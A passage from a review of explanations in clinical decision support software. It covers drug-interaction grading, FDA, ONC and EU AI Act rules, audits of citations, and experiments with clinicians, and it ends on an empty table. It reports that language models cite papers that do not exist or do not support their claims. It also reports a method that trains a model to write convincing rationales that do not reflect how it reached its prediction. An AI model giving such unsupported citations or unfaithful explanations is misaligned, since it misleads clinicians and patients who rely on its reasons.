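Other comparisons have found similar differences. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found that 37% of the interactions in the reference work Stockley's were rated severe, compared with 0.9% of those in the database MediQ. 110 drug pairs were rated mild in MediQ and severe in Stockley's.

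A high rate of agreement between drug interaction databases can be misleading. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* compared Drugs.com with WebMD on 19,652 drug pairs and found that they agreed on 77%. But about nine-tenths of those agreements were pairs for which neither site listed an interaction. Of the 5,902 pairs for which at least one site listed an interaction, the two sites gave the same grade to 1,419, or 24%.

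### Urgency levels on a card

The urgency level on a CDS Hooks card is a separate label that describes the "urgency and/or importance" of the content. HL7 (2023) defines three levels: "info" is guidance that may be of interest, "warning" is urgent or highly relevant information that the clinician should consider, and "critical" is something to address immediately. Under an older, stricter HL7 definition, "critical" meant that the software should not let the clinician proceed.

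These levels express urgency, which differs from both probability and severity. An interaction that damages the kidneys over several years may be major but not urgent, while a missing dose instruction may be urgent because the pharmacy is about to dispense the drug. For the woman on warfarin, "warning" would be a reasonable choice. A bleed could be grave but is unlikely, and the doctor may have good reasons to continue and check her INR.

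The hospital or the software company has to decide how to map a database's grades to these levels, and that decision can determine whether an alert interrupts the doctor. If a hospital marked every "major" interaction as "critical", 65 of the 107 pairs in the Emirates study would produce critical cards with Micromedex and 17 would with Lexicomp.

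## Whether explanations should be required: the arguments and the law

Writers on medical AI disagree about whether software should have to give reasons for its suggestions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question, published over six years, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Most of the debate is about "black boxes", learned models too complex for anyone to follow. It also matters for systems built on rules and knowledge graphs, which can give reasons that a black box cannot, because a hospital choosing between the two kinds of system needs to know how useful those reasons are.

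### Reasons as a check on errors

Some writers, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, hold that a clinician who is responsible for a decision must be able to say why she made it, and that "the software advised it" is not enough. Floridi and his colleagues proposed adding a principle of "explicability" to the four that medical ethics already uses (autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm). Under this principle, people should be able to understand how a system works, and someone should be responsible for how it works.

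Others on this side argue from evidence-based medicine, which asks clinicians to fit the best evidence to each patient. Blackman and Veerapen quote a comparison with lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe as a mood stabiliser without fully knowing how it works. A psychiatrist considering lithium still knows which facts about the patient she is taking into account, and can decide against it if the patient is very unlike the people in the trials. If software weighs the facts without disclosing them, she can't make that judgement.

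Blackman and Veerapen disagree, arguing that a clinician can still compare her patient with the people whose data the developers used, even if the model is a black box. They also object that many writers equate using an unexplained tool with letting it determine the decision.

Their comparison can reveal that a patient belongs to a group the developers didn't study, but not a mistake about one patient. The woman on warfarin may closely resemble the patients in the Ontario study and still have an outdated medication list. A doctor would notice that only if the software showed which entry it had used. The case for giving reasons is therefore strongest for errors in the patient's data, which the doctor can check more easily than the pharmacology.

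If these writers are right, clinicians who see reasons should reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, as in the earlier example of Hospital A.

### Performance before explanation

Alex John London, also a philosopher, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they were justified because experience and trials showed that it was effective. London thinks software should meet the same standard, and that choosing a less accurate system because it gives explanations will deprive some patients of a correct diagnosis.

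He is also wary of explanations based on mechanisms, because medicine's causal knowledge is so incomplete that a convincing explanation can be wrong. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known example. Doctors had been giving certain drugs to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, on the reasonable theory that suppressing the irregular beats would prevent sudden death. In the trial, the drugs suppressed the beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who did not.

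Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam went further in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), arguing that explanations can give false reassurance. Their main example is the heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model. If the map highlights part of a lung, a radiologist may assume that the model detected the same sign of pneumonia she sees there, but the map doesn't show what the model detected in that area. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, and would keep explanation methods for developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour as a whole.

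One objection is that a model's performance does not carry over to new places as reliably as a drug's. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. They reply that this calls for better testing and for openness about how developers built the model. An explanation would not have solved the problem, since a system can give plausible reasons and still fail in a new hospital.

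Another objection is that accurate advice helps only if people use it well. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues barely improved, although most of the advice they received was right. London's supporters could reasonably answer that researchers should test the clinician and the software together. Figures for the software alone, which are usually all that developers have, would then not be enough.

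Ghassemi and her colleagues were criticising post-hoc explanations, and a rule trace is not one. A trace can still falsely reassure clinicians if it omits a guideline criterion that the software could not check, such as cancer stage in the breast-imaging tool.

On this view, reasons make advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong. Clinicians who see the reasons would therefore accept more right and more wrong advice, as they did at Hospital B, and the way to improve their decisions would be to improve the advice.

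### Systems that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts much of the criticism of post-hoc explanations but draws a different conclusion. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that developers should build models that people can read. If a separate explanation matched a black box in every case, it would be equivalent to the black box and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If explanations are right 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a particular one is among the 10% that are wrong.

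She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example involves COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A program that learns rules from data produced a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS. Although these rules were learned rather than written by hand, they run the same way as Rule 12 and can produce the same kind of trace.

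However, such results come mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. Nobody can write three rules for interpreting a mammogram from its pixels. Some writers cited in Blackman and Veerapen's review also fear that demanding readable models would push developers towards simpler methods and smaller datasets, making their advice less accurate.

Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions also report the accuracy of the best readable models. If one of them does as well, the black box is not justified; otherwise, a hospital can see how much accuracy it would give up by choosing a readable model. The size of a model is a harder problem, because a doctor can read Rule 12 but not a thousand interacting rules. Even the edges that TxGNN's explainer kept are far too many to read.

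Rudin's argument implies that clinicians should catch more errors with a readable system than with an equally accurate black box and a post-hoc explanation, because the readable system shows them the step that went wrong. This might not happen at the bedside, where a line of reasoning found afterwards can be as convincing as the one the system used. Reasons that match what the system did would then be more useful to the pharmacists and engineers who look for faults than to the doctor who receives the advice.

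### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that clinicians can review the reasons for its suggestions, but it does not require all clinical software to provide explanations. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation. The current version, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington saw helpful clarifications in the 6 January version but no fundamental deregulation.

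The exemption covers software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a practice guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
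4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The check on the woman's antibiotic order meets the first two criteria because it uses a finished culture result, which counts as medical information, and does not analyse the raw signal from a test. A single blood glucose result is also medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that interprets the stream is still a device.

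The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of software that meets the third criterion. Advice to prescribe one particular drug is a less clear case, because the agency reads the criterion as covering options for the clinician to consider, not a specific instruction about treatment. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, and its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic. A card that offered only amoxicillin when three other antibiotics were equally suitable would be harder to defend than one that listed all four.

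### What a clinician needs in order to review the basis

The fourth criterion is the closest US device law comes to requiring an explanation. The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting it, which might apply to the warfarin check as follows.

| FDA recommendation | For the warfarin check |
|---|---|
| State the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients | Helps doctors choose an antibiotic for adults on warfarin when the choice is not urgent |
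| Identify the inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | New order, medication list, urine culture and allergy list, all up to date |
| Describe the logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies | Expert rule based on a decision table; evidence on bleeding from older people in Ontario; share of past cases in which the advice was right |
| Show relevant facts about this patient, including what is missing or unexpected | Warfarin entry copied from 2024; no sign that anyone asked about allergies |

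The description of the data should let a clinician judge whether the people studied resemble her own patients. The validation results should identify groups for which the software is untested or its performance varies widely. The agency also mentions guidelines "with the date or version", which is more than a CDS Hooks card has to show. To explain how the logic applied to one patient, it suggests matching her data to the criteria in a guideline, as a rule trace does. Developers of proprietary software should provide this background too. To avoid overloading clinicians, they should put the facts most important to the decision first and make further detail available.

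The recommendations do not include a confidence value for each suggestion or a severity label. A learned model can qualify, because the FDA accepts machine learning as one of the approaches a developer may describe. The agency therefore asks for both reasons and validation but, unlike Rudin, does not insist on a model that people can read. A path that a program looked up after a model had scored a drug would fit this criterion poorly, because the score was not based on it.

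The FDA's guidance lets a developer put the purpose, the inputs and the description of the logic in either the software or its labelling, which includes the manual, so a doctor may not see them alongside a suggestion. Only the facts about the patient have to appear in the output. The criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask all of them to show that clinicians catch errors.

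Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a suggestion. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can be exempt from device regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot. The agency draws this line by type of decision, but a doctor in a crowded clinic may have just as little time to review an antibiotic order that isn't considered time-critical.

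The guidance is not binding, so a developer may meet the criterion in another way. Software that fails any of the four criteria remains a device. It is not banned, but the FDA may require the developer to submit evidence before selling it.

### Labels for decision tools in health records

A separate set of US rules covers the software that holds patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme, which hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified software to offer "source attributes", or information about decision tools, from the start of 2025.

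ONC's *DSI Explainer* (2024) gives 13 attributes for evidence-based tools, such as rules that apply a guideline, and 31 for predictive tools, such as a model that estimates the risk of sepsis. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), four were already part of the older requirements:

- the bibliographic citation;
- the developer;
- the source of funding;
- the release date and any revision date.

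The other nine items for evidence-based tools cover whether the tool uses particular demographic facts, social circumstances or health assessments. The longer list for predictive tools, often called a model card, also covers intended and inappropriate uses, training data, validation, performance and maintenance. Users had to be able to open a plain-language description on the screen, either by drilling down or by following a link. The developer had to supply the content only for tools that it provided itself.

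These attributes describe a tool as a whole and are the same for every patient, so they could not show that the woman's warfarin entry is out of date. Her warning may not have needed the attributes anyway, because ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) mentions drug-interaction checks separately from both kinds of tool.

A label can, however, reveal a fault that an explanation for one patient would hide. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study in *Science* of a program that selected patients for extra care. The program used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients often had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the program underestimated how ill they were. An explanation that a patient scored low because his costs were low would have been faithful and might have seemed reasonable. A hospital could detect the fault from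 a label stating that the developers had trained the program to predict costs.

### The HTI-5 rule

In late 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed removing the model card requirement. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the December date for the change to model cards. Developers of certified software will also no longer have to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

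It is less clear whether a rule's citation, developer, funding source and revision date are still required. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists paragraph (b)(11)(iv) of the regulation among the parts removed. In the ONC text from 2025, that paragraph contains both lists of attributes, so deleting all of it would also remove these four. But Pennic describes the deleted requirements as ones for predictive tools, and Nonalgorithmic reports only the loss of the 31 predictive attributes. The law firm Reed Smith noted in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* that certified software would still have to support both kinds of tool under the proposal, but support for a tool does not guarantee a label. A hospital that wants these details can require them in its contract with the supplier.

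*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states ONC's general aim, which is to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's specific reasons for dropping model cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

The California Department of Justice had objected to the proposal in February. ONC had argued that most clinicians "lack the time or technical background" to use the attributes, and that there was no public evidence that anyone had looked at one. The state's attorney general replied that his office had been questioning hospitals about their decision tools since 2022, and that many had relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was unbiased and generally could not see how it worked. He also cited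 a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. He argued that if the cards were hard to use, the government should improve them.

Neither side had good evidence about whether people used the model cards. The requirement had been in force for only a year when ONC proposed to drop it, and a lack of published records does not show that nobody read the cards. California's survey shows that people value the information, but not that they act on it. The attorney general's better evidence is that the coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

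Nonalgorithmic reports a stronger argument from some public comments on the proposal, that model cards are read mainly by the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety, so it matters little that doctors don't open them. ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap, because tools that meet the four criteria are outside the FDA's device rules. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation to meet the fourth criterion, so they still have a reason to do it. But after December, record certification will no longer require it for predictive tools.

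### The European Union's AI Act

The EU treats the warfarin warning differently. Its Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, whereas the FDA lists such warnings among its examples of software that can be exempt. Under EU device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an outside body. If software that needs this assessment also counts as AI, the AI Act classes it as high-risk.

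A hand-written rule may not count as AI under the Act, whose introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people but includes those that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, so MYCIN would probably qualify. A single alert like Rule 12 might not, but the device rules would still apply to it.

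Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. They must describe the system's technical means of explaining its output only "where applicable", so the article does not guarantee a reason for every suggestion.

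Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system and stay aware of automation bias. An explanation could help with several of these, but the article leaves the method to the developer and the hospital.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right belongs to the patient and applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but not ordinary advice on treatment. The woman on warfarin could not use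 Article 86 to ask why software had suggested amoxicillin.

An amendment in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The later date therefore applies to most recommenders that advise on diagnosis or treatment.

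## Audits of whether displayed paths and citations are correct

An auditor can check much of what a recommender displays without asking a clinician to decide anything. For the woman on warfarin, the auditor could confirm that the Ontario study exists and read it to see whether it supports the warning. They could also check that the rule trace covers every condition of Rule 12, or insert a false fact into the trace and see whether the software rejects it. Auditors can run such checks on thousands of suggestions. But the checks test only the display, so a system could pass all of them and still give bad advice.

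### What counts as a correct citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The Ontario study, for example, exists and supports the warning about bleeding, but it is less adequate for a 40-year-old patient because it covered only older people.

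An audit of whether cited references exist needs a rule for borderline cases, because a reference with a misspelt author or the wrong year may still lead to the right paper. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, corrected such errors and counted a reference as fabricated only if it could not be traced by either its title or its DOI, the paper's permanent identifier. A stricter rule would count more references from the same answers as fabricated.

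Citations to a patient's record need the same two levels of checking. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate hospital records, first counts how many of the cited entries the system retrieved. It then splits the report into single claims and counts each as supported only if the cited entry backs it, belongs to the right patient and hospital stay, and matches the claim's timing. A citation for "The patient takes warfarin" could pass the first check but fail the second if the only entry cited were from 2024.

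### Citations in answers from language models

SourceCheckup, an automated method that Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests whether cited sources support the statements in medical answers from language models. Its main result, as summarised by Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, was that the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of responses. A response with nine supported statements and one unsupported statement would therefore fail. Models that retrieved documents before answering could also fail, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*.

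A 2026 audit suggests that models that can search now cite real papers that don't support their claims more often than they invent papers. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave AI agents unsolved biomedical research questions and access to ten databases. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, only 0.7% led to no paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim. For example, one agent gave a roughly correct figure for how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, but cited the PubMed number of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

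A language model made these judgements, and a second model from a different family put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Jeong has not yet compared either model's judgements with those of human experts. The questions came from research, so the rate for bedside questions may differ. A doctor who only checks that a link works would miss nearly all of these errors.

Two other studies from 2026 examined tools that clinicians use, but neither reports how often a citation supports its claim. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* measured whether different people get the same references from the same request. All five searchers who entered a clinical request into the medical search engine OpenEvidence received the same six articles. Over two requests, its consistency score was 87, compared with 63 for Perplexity and 21 for ChatGPT. Consistency makes a tool easier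 to audit because the doctor sees the same references that the auditor checked, but a consistent tool can still return the same unsuitable paper every time.

In the other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers and said which they preferred. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence came first on all five scales. Its largest lead was on source quality, where its win rate was 39 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

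That result is weak evidence about whether the citations were correct, because the main analysis used answers with the citations hidden, so physicians were judging how well sourced the text seemed. A third of the physicians did see citations, and the results were similar, but the median time for a comparison was about two minutes, too short to read many papers. Physicians who rated the same pair also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify, with a kappa of 0.09.

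### A graph with a paper behind each edge

A knowledge graph can supply the citation along with the fact. Ahmed and colleagues built HEG-TKG, a graph covering six rare nerve and muscle diseases. Each of its 6,316 edges carries the PubMed number of at least one paper. Language models extracted most of these edges from abstracts, with a supporting quotation for each. Gold edges come from curated references or agree with them, silver edges are supported by two models or two papers, and bronze edges rest on one model's extraction from one paper. In testing, 89% of the edges the system retrieved were bronze.

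The researchers wrote 36 clinical scenarios about pairs of diseases that doctors can confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. GPT-4.1 answered each scenario under three conditions: with no evidence, with passages from reference works and abstracts, and with edges from the graph and their PubMed numbers.

With the graph, the answers cited 203 papers, all of which existed and concerned the right group of diseases. The other two conditions produced no usable PubMed numbers. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceable answers require graph structure, but their comparison cannot establish this because the prompts also differed. The graph prompt contained the PubMed numbers and told the model to preserve them. The text passages came without numbers, and that prompt asked only for phrases such as "per GeneReviews". A fairer test would include the PubMed number beside each passage.

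The researchers also asked three models to cite PubMed identifiers without giving them any evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 identifiers, of which 34 did not exist, 455 belonged to papers in other fields and 88 (15%) were relevant. The researchers sorted the papers by keywords, so they may have misclassified some, but the result is still far worse than in Jeong's audit, where the agents could search and most of their citations led to a suitable paper. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving a model identifiers to copy, whether from a graph or from search results.

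Only 37% of claims in the graph condition had a citation, given as a PubMed number, yet Ahmed and colleagues put verifiability at 100% because the system stores all the edges it supplied for each answer. There are 181 edges per answer on average, so a doctor checking one uncited claim would have a lot to search. The prompt also encouraged the model to add its own clinical knowledge, so some uncited claims probably have no supporting edge.

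The researchers took 200 pairs of a claim and a cited paper and had GPT-4.1 check whether each paper's abstract supported the claim.

| Verdict on the abstract | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States or implies the claim | 106 | 53% |
| Neither supports nor contradicts it | 92 | 46% |
| Contradicts it | 2 | 1% |

The paper's headline figure of 99% combines the first two rows, so it means "not contradicted". The full text of a cited paper may support some claims in the middle row, because guideline abstracts often list topics without giving findings. None of the seven claims with a gold citation had direct support in the abstract, and five of the seven cited the same guideline. But the middle row also contains real errors. One claim about recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, cited a paper on a muscle disease that affects the eyes. A neurologist had separately flagged that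 paper as off topic. Another weakness is that the same model wrote the answers and judged them.

Three neurologists also scored answers from 1 to 5 without being told which system had produced them. They saw answers written with the graph and answers written with no evidence, but none based on the text passages. Each neurologist rated the graph answers as more verifiable, by 1.65, 0.67 and 1.30 points. The smallest gain came from a trainee who marked answers down for citing facts that specialists already know. No neurologist's scores for safety or completeness differed significantly between the two kinds of answer. The graph answers contained PubMed numbers and gold, silver or bronze labels, so the blinding was limited.

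Language models judged verifiability poorly when they had only the text. Three small models gave all three conditions between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5. When the researchers gave them the results of the PubMed check, the scores for the two conditions without usable citations fell to about 1.4, while the graph answers stayed at about 4.6. An automated auditor therefore needs access to the sources, or it may reward answers that only look well referenced.

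Ahmed and colleagues planted 15 false statements in the evidence that the graph supplied. The model's answer stayed correct in 12 cases, mixed true and false statements in one, and repeated the false statement in two. In one of those two, it advised against corticosteroids for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although they are standard treatment. The researchers count all 15 as detectable because a reader could follow the citation, but they did not test whether clinicians would follow it.

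The 12 correct answers are reassuring about safety but not about faithfulness, because the model contradicted the evidence in its prompt and so did not base those answers on it. Changing the evidence and rerunning the model, as in the edge-removal test for TxGNN, can reveal this, but checking citations cannot.

### Missing evidence and planted faults in a rule trace

Traces are easier to audit when a fixed program writes them. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, 2026) describes the CKG Clinical Explanation Engine, which explains the scores that a separate knowledge-graph program gives patients for dengue, malaria and influenza. The engine turns the scores and the patient's data into facts, applies written rules to them and records each step. It can recommend only the tests and treatments listed in a catalogue.

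A blank in a patient's data can mean that nobody did a test, while a zero can mean that somebody did it and the result did not point to the disease. A program that treats the two alike may order a test again or rule out a disease for lack of data. Das avoids this by recording three things separately for each finding: whether the patient's data include it, how completely the graph represents it, and how strongly it counts towards the disease. One patient with suspected dengue had findings of all these kinds:

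| State of the evidence | Example | How the engine treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, counts towards dengue | Concentrated blood, a sign of fluid loss | Lists it as support |
| Observed, adds nothing | Data on low white blood cells | Keeps it as observed, not missing |
| Observed, only partly represented | Some other important findings | Reports incomplete coverage, but no reason to test |
| Not observed | Tests for the virus | May recommend a test if the catalogue lists one |

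Das tested whether the distinctions matter by rerunning 90 traces, covering 30 patients and three diseases, with partly represented evidence treated as missing. The recommendations changed in 20 traces. In 10 dengue traces, the program could no longer use the concentrated blood as a warning sign, so it recommended fluids and rest rather than urgent review. In the other 10, it added a test for dengue or influenza. A simpler test, which removed the "partial" label but kept the underlying numbers, changed the wording of all 90 reports but none of the recommendations, so an auditor who compared only the wording could not have told which change affected the recommendations.

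The wider audit covered 11,289 patients and 33,867 traces, one for each patient and disease. Every report had the required fields, and all 203,202 numbers that the engine copied between sheets matched. The records of whether a finding was available and how well the graph represented it were consistent in 99.29% of 1.7 million rows. The other 12,117 rows followed five recurring patterns in which the data contained a finding but a second sheet listed it as missing.

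The engine uses the first record, so the second sheet's label could not trigger an unnecessary test by itself. If the first record wrongly lists a test result as available, the engine may fail to recommend a test the patient needs, which is more worrying than an unnecessary test. Das did not check these records against the original patient files.

For the planted faults, Das made five altered copies of each of the 90 traces, each with one fault:

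- a conclusion with no supporting facts;
- a false fact about the patient;
- a rule that does not exist;
- a source that does not exist;
- a test that is not in the catalogue.

The engine's validator caught all 450 faults and accepted all 90 original traces. Both results are needed, because a validator that rejected everything would also have caught all 450 faults.

The validator can detect each of these faults by lookup. In the warfarin case, a similar program would reject a trace that cited a nonexistent Rule 99, or one that included warfarin when the woman's medication list did not. But if the author of Rule 12 had entered the wrong antibiotic, the trace would still pass, because it would name a real rule, match real data and recommend a permitted action. It would also pass if the warfarin entry were two years out of date.

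These checks test what Das calls structural validity. Das distinguishes this from semantic validity, which requires the rules and graph to express the intended medical knowledge correctly, and clinical validity, which requires better decisions or outcomes. Reviewers compared the engine's recommendation policy with clinical guidelines, but nobody tested whether its advice was right for these patients. The 10 lost warnings therefore show that merging the categories can change advice, but not that those patients needed urgent care.

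### Preferences and simulated trust

Some researchers instead ask people which explanation they prefer. Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, trained a small language model to predict whether a patient would have a particular disease at the next hospital visit and to explain why, using paths from a medical graph. A professor of medicine and a student in a combined medical and research degree compared its explanations with those of the same model before this training. Across 115 cases, they preferred the trained model's explanations in 96.5% of cases for clarity, 94.8% for relevance and 98.3% for correctness.

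These figures do not isolate the graph's effect, because the untrained model lacked both the graph and training on the task. Only 47% of its predictions on the test data were correct, compared with about 85% for the trained model. The raters also saw the true outcome beside each pair of answers, so they could have preferred an explanation because it led to the right prediction, even if its reasoning was no better.

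Wang and colleagues had trained a version without the graph, which would have been a better comparison, but the raters never saw its explanations. That version's accuracy was 86%, and it was worse than the graph version at ranking patients by risk. Both raters judged 55 of the cases, but the paper has unfilled symbols where the values for their agreement should be.

The training method raises a further doubt about faithfulness. To produce the example explanations, the researchers gave GPT-4o the correct answers and told it to reason as if it did not know them. They kept only the explanations that reached the correct conclusion. A model trained on these examples may learn to write a convincing case for a prediction without reporting how it made that prediction.

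*Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of traditional Chinese medicine, replaced human raters with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another language model played the patient in 30 consultations, and Claude rated them from the patient's point of view. Its ratings on five trust-related questions averaged 2.97 out of 5 when the system used its knowledge graph and 2.22 when it did not. The paper reports this difference as a very large effect on trust.

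A model filled in the questionnaire in this experiment, so the ratings don't show a change in any person's trust, and the model had no stake in whether the diagnosis was right. The ratings might still predict what patients would answer, but the researchers did not compare them with patients' answers, and they acknowledge that the system needs a study with real users. The comparison also did not separate right diagnoses from wrong ones, so the graph may have made both more persuasive. In a separate test on more than 2,000 records, the system's first-choice diagnosis was right only 47% of the time.

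The same study tested whether references make treatment advice more credible. The model rated advice with references at 4.21 and advice without them at 2.95. The researchers excluded five of the 30 cases from this comparison because the system returned no valid references for them. An audit of citations would have counted those five as failures.

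## Experiments in which clinicians see reasons for a suggestion

An explanation that passes every audit may still have no effect on decisions. To test whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it, and score the results separately for right and wrong advice. Few experiments do all of this. Of the main ones, only those on TxGNN and DIAGLINK used knowledge graphs. The others tested learned models, but they are relevant because a rule-based or graph-based system could present its reasons in similar ways. None of them gave clinicians a rule trace.

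### Judging drugs with graph paths

Huang and colleagues' study of TxGNN, which suggests existing drugs for diseases with few treatments, comes closest to a direct test of graph paths. They recruited five practising physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each participant looked at 16 of TxGNN's suggestions, decided whether the drug could treat the disease and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. The screen showed the paths behind the prediction for some suggestions, and only the prediction and a confidence score for the rest. The researchers varied the order and which suggestions appeared with which display, so that an easy set of drugs would not favour one display.

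Participants were 46% more accurate (p = 0.044) and 49% more confident (p = 0.004) when they saw paths explaining the predictions, and they took longer to decide. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. Eight said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations.

The accuracy result is hard to interpret because the paths could have raised scores simply by leading experts to accept more suggestions. Of the 16 suggestions, 12 were right, so someone who accepted all of them would score 75%. The 46% increase is presumably relative to the score without paths, as the figure for confidence must be. If so, the score without paths was at most 68%, since a 46% increase from anything higher would exceed 100%. Experts who saw only the predictions therefore did worse, on average, than someone who always agreed with TxGNN, which means they rejected some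 correct suggestions.

Whether participants rejected wrong suggestions depends on their starting score. If they began with 8 right answers out of 16, a 46% increase gives just under 12, which they could reach by accepting every suggestion. If they began with 10, it gives between 14 and 15, which would require rejecting at least two of the four wrong suggestions. The paper's main text gives no separate score for the wrong suggestions. Huang and colleagues report that paths made participants more confident in the right suggestions and helped experts find the points where a prediction failed. The second effect would be more valuable, but the combined score cannot confirm it. Even a separate score would rest on only 48 judgments, about half of them made with paths.

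The statistics are also fragile. All 192 judgments came from 12 people, some of whom the researchers knew personally, and the tests did not adjust for the number of comparisons. The setting favoured explanations, because participants were assessing research ideas in a session of about an hour, with no patient waiting. A doctor about to sign an antibiotic order may not spend the extra time the paths required.

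### A consultation with a graph on the screen

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested *DIAGLINK*, a graph-based system, in a setting closer to a consultation. DIAGLINK takes the patient's history by text chat, then combines a language model's diagnoses with diseases that lie close to the patient's symptoms in PrimeKG, the medical graph described earlier. On one screen, the physician sees three candidate diagnoses, a graph of the symptoms, drugs and paths connected with them, and written reasoning. Bars show how likely the system considers each diagnosis, and the depth of their colour shows how serious it would be to miss it.

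Twelve physicians took part, along with 12 people who each played a patient from a training case for doctors. Each physician saw three of these patients, using a different version of the software for each. The basic version had the same graph and language model as the full system, but physicians had to take the history and search for information themselves. The delayed version was the full system, except that it showed its diagnoses only after the physician gave explicit confirmation.

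| Version | Correct first diagnosis (of 12) | Correct diagnosis among the top three (of 12) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
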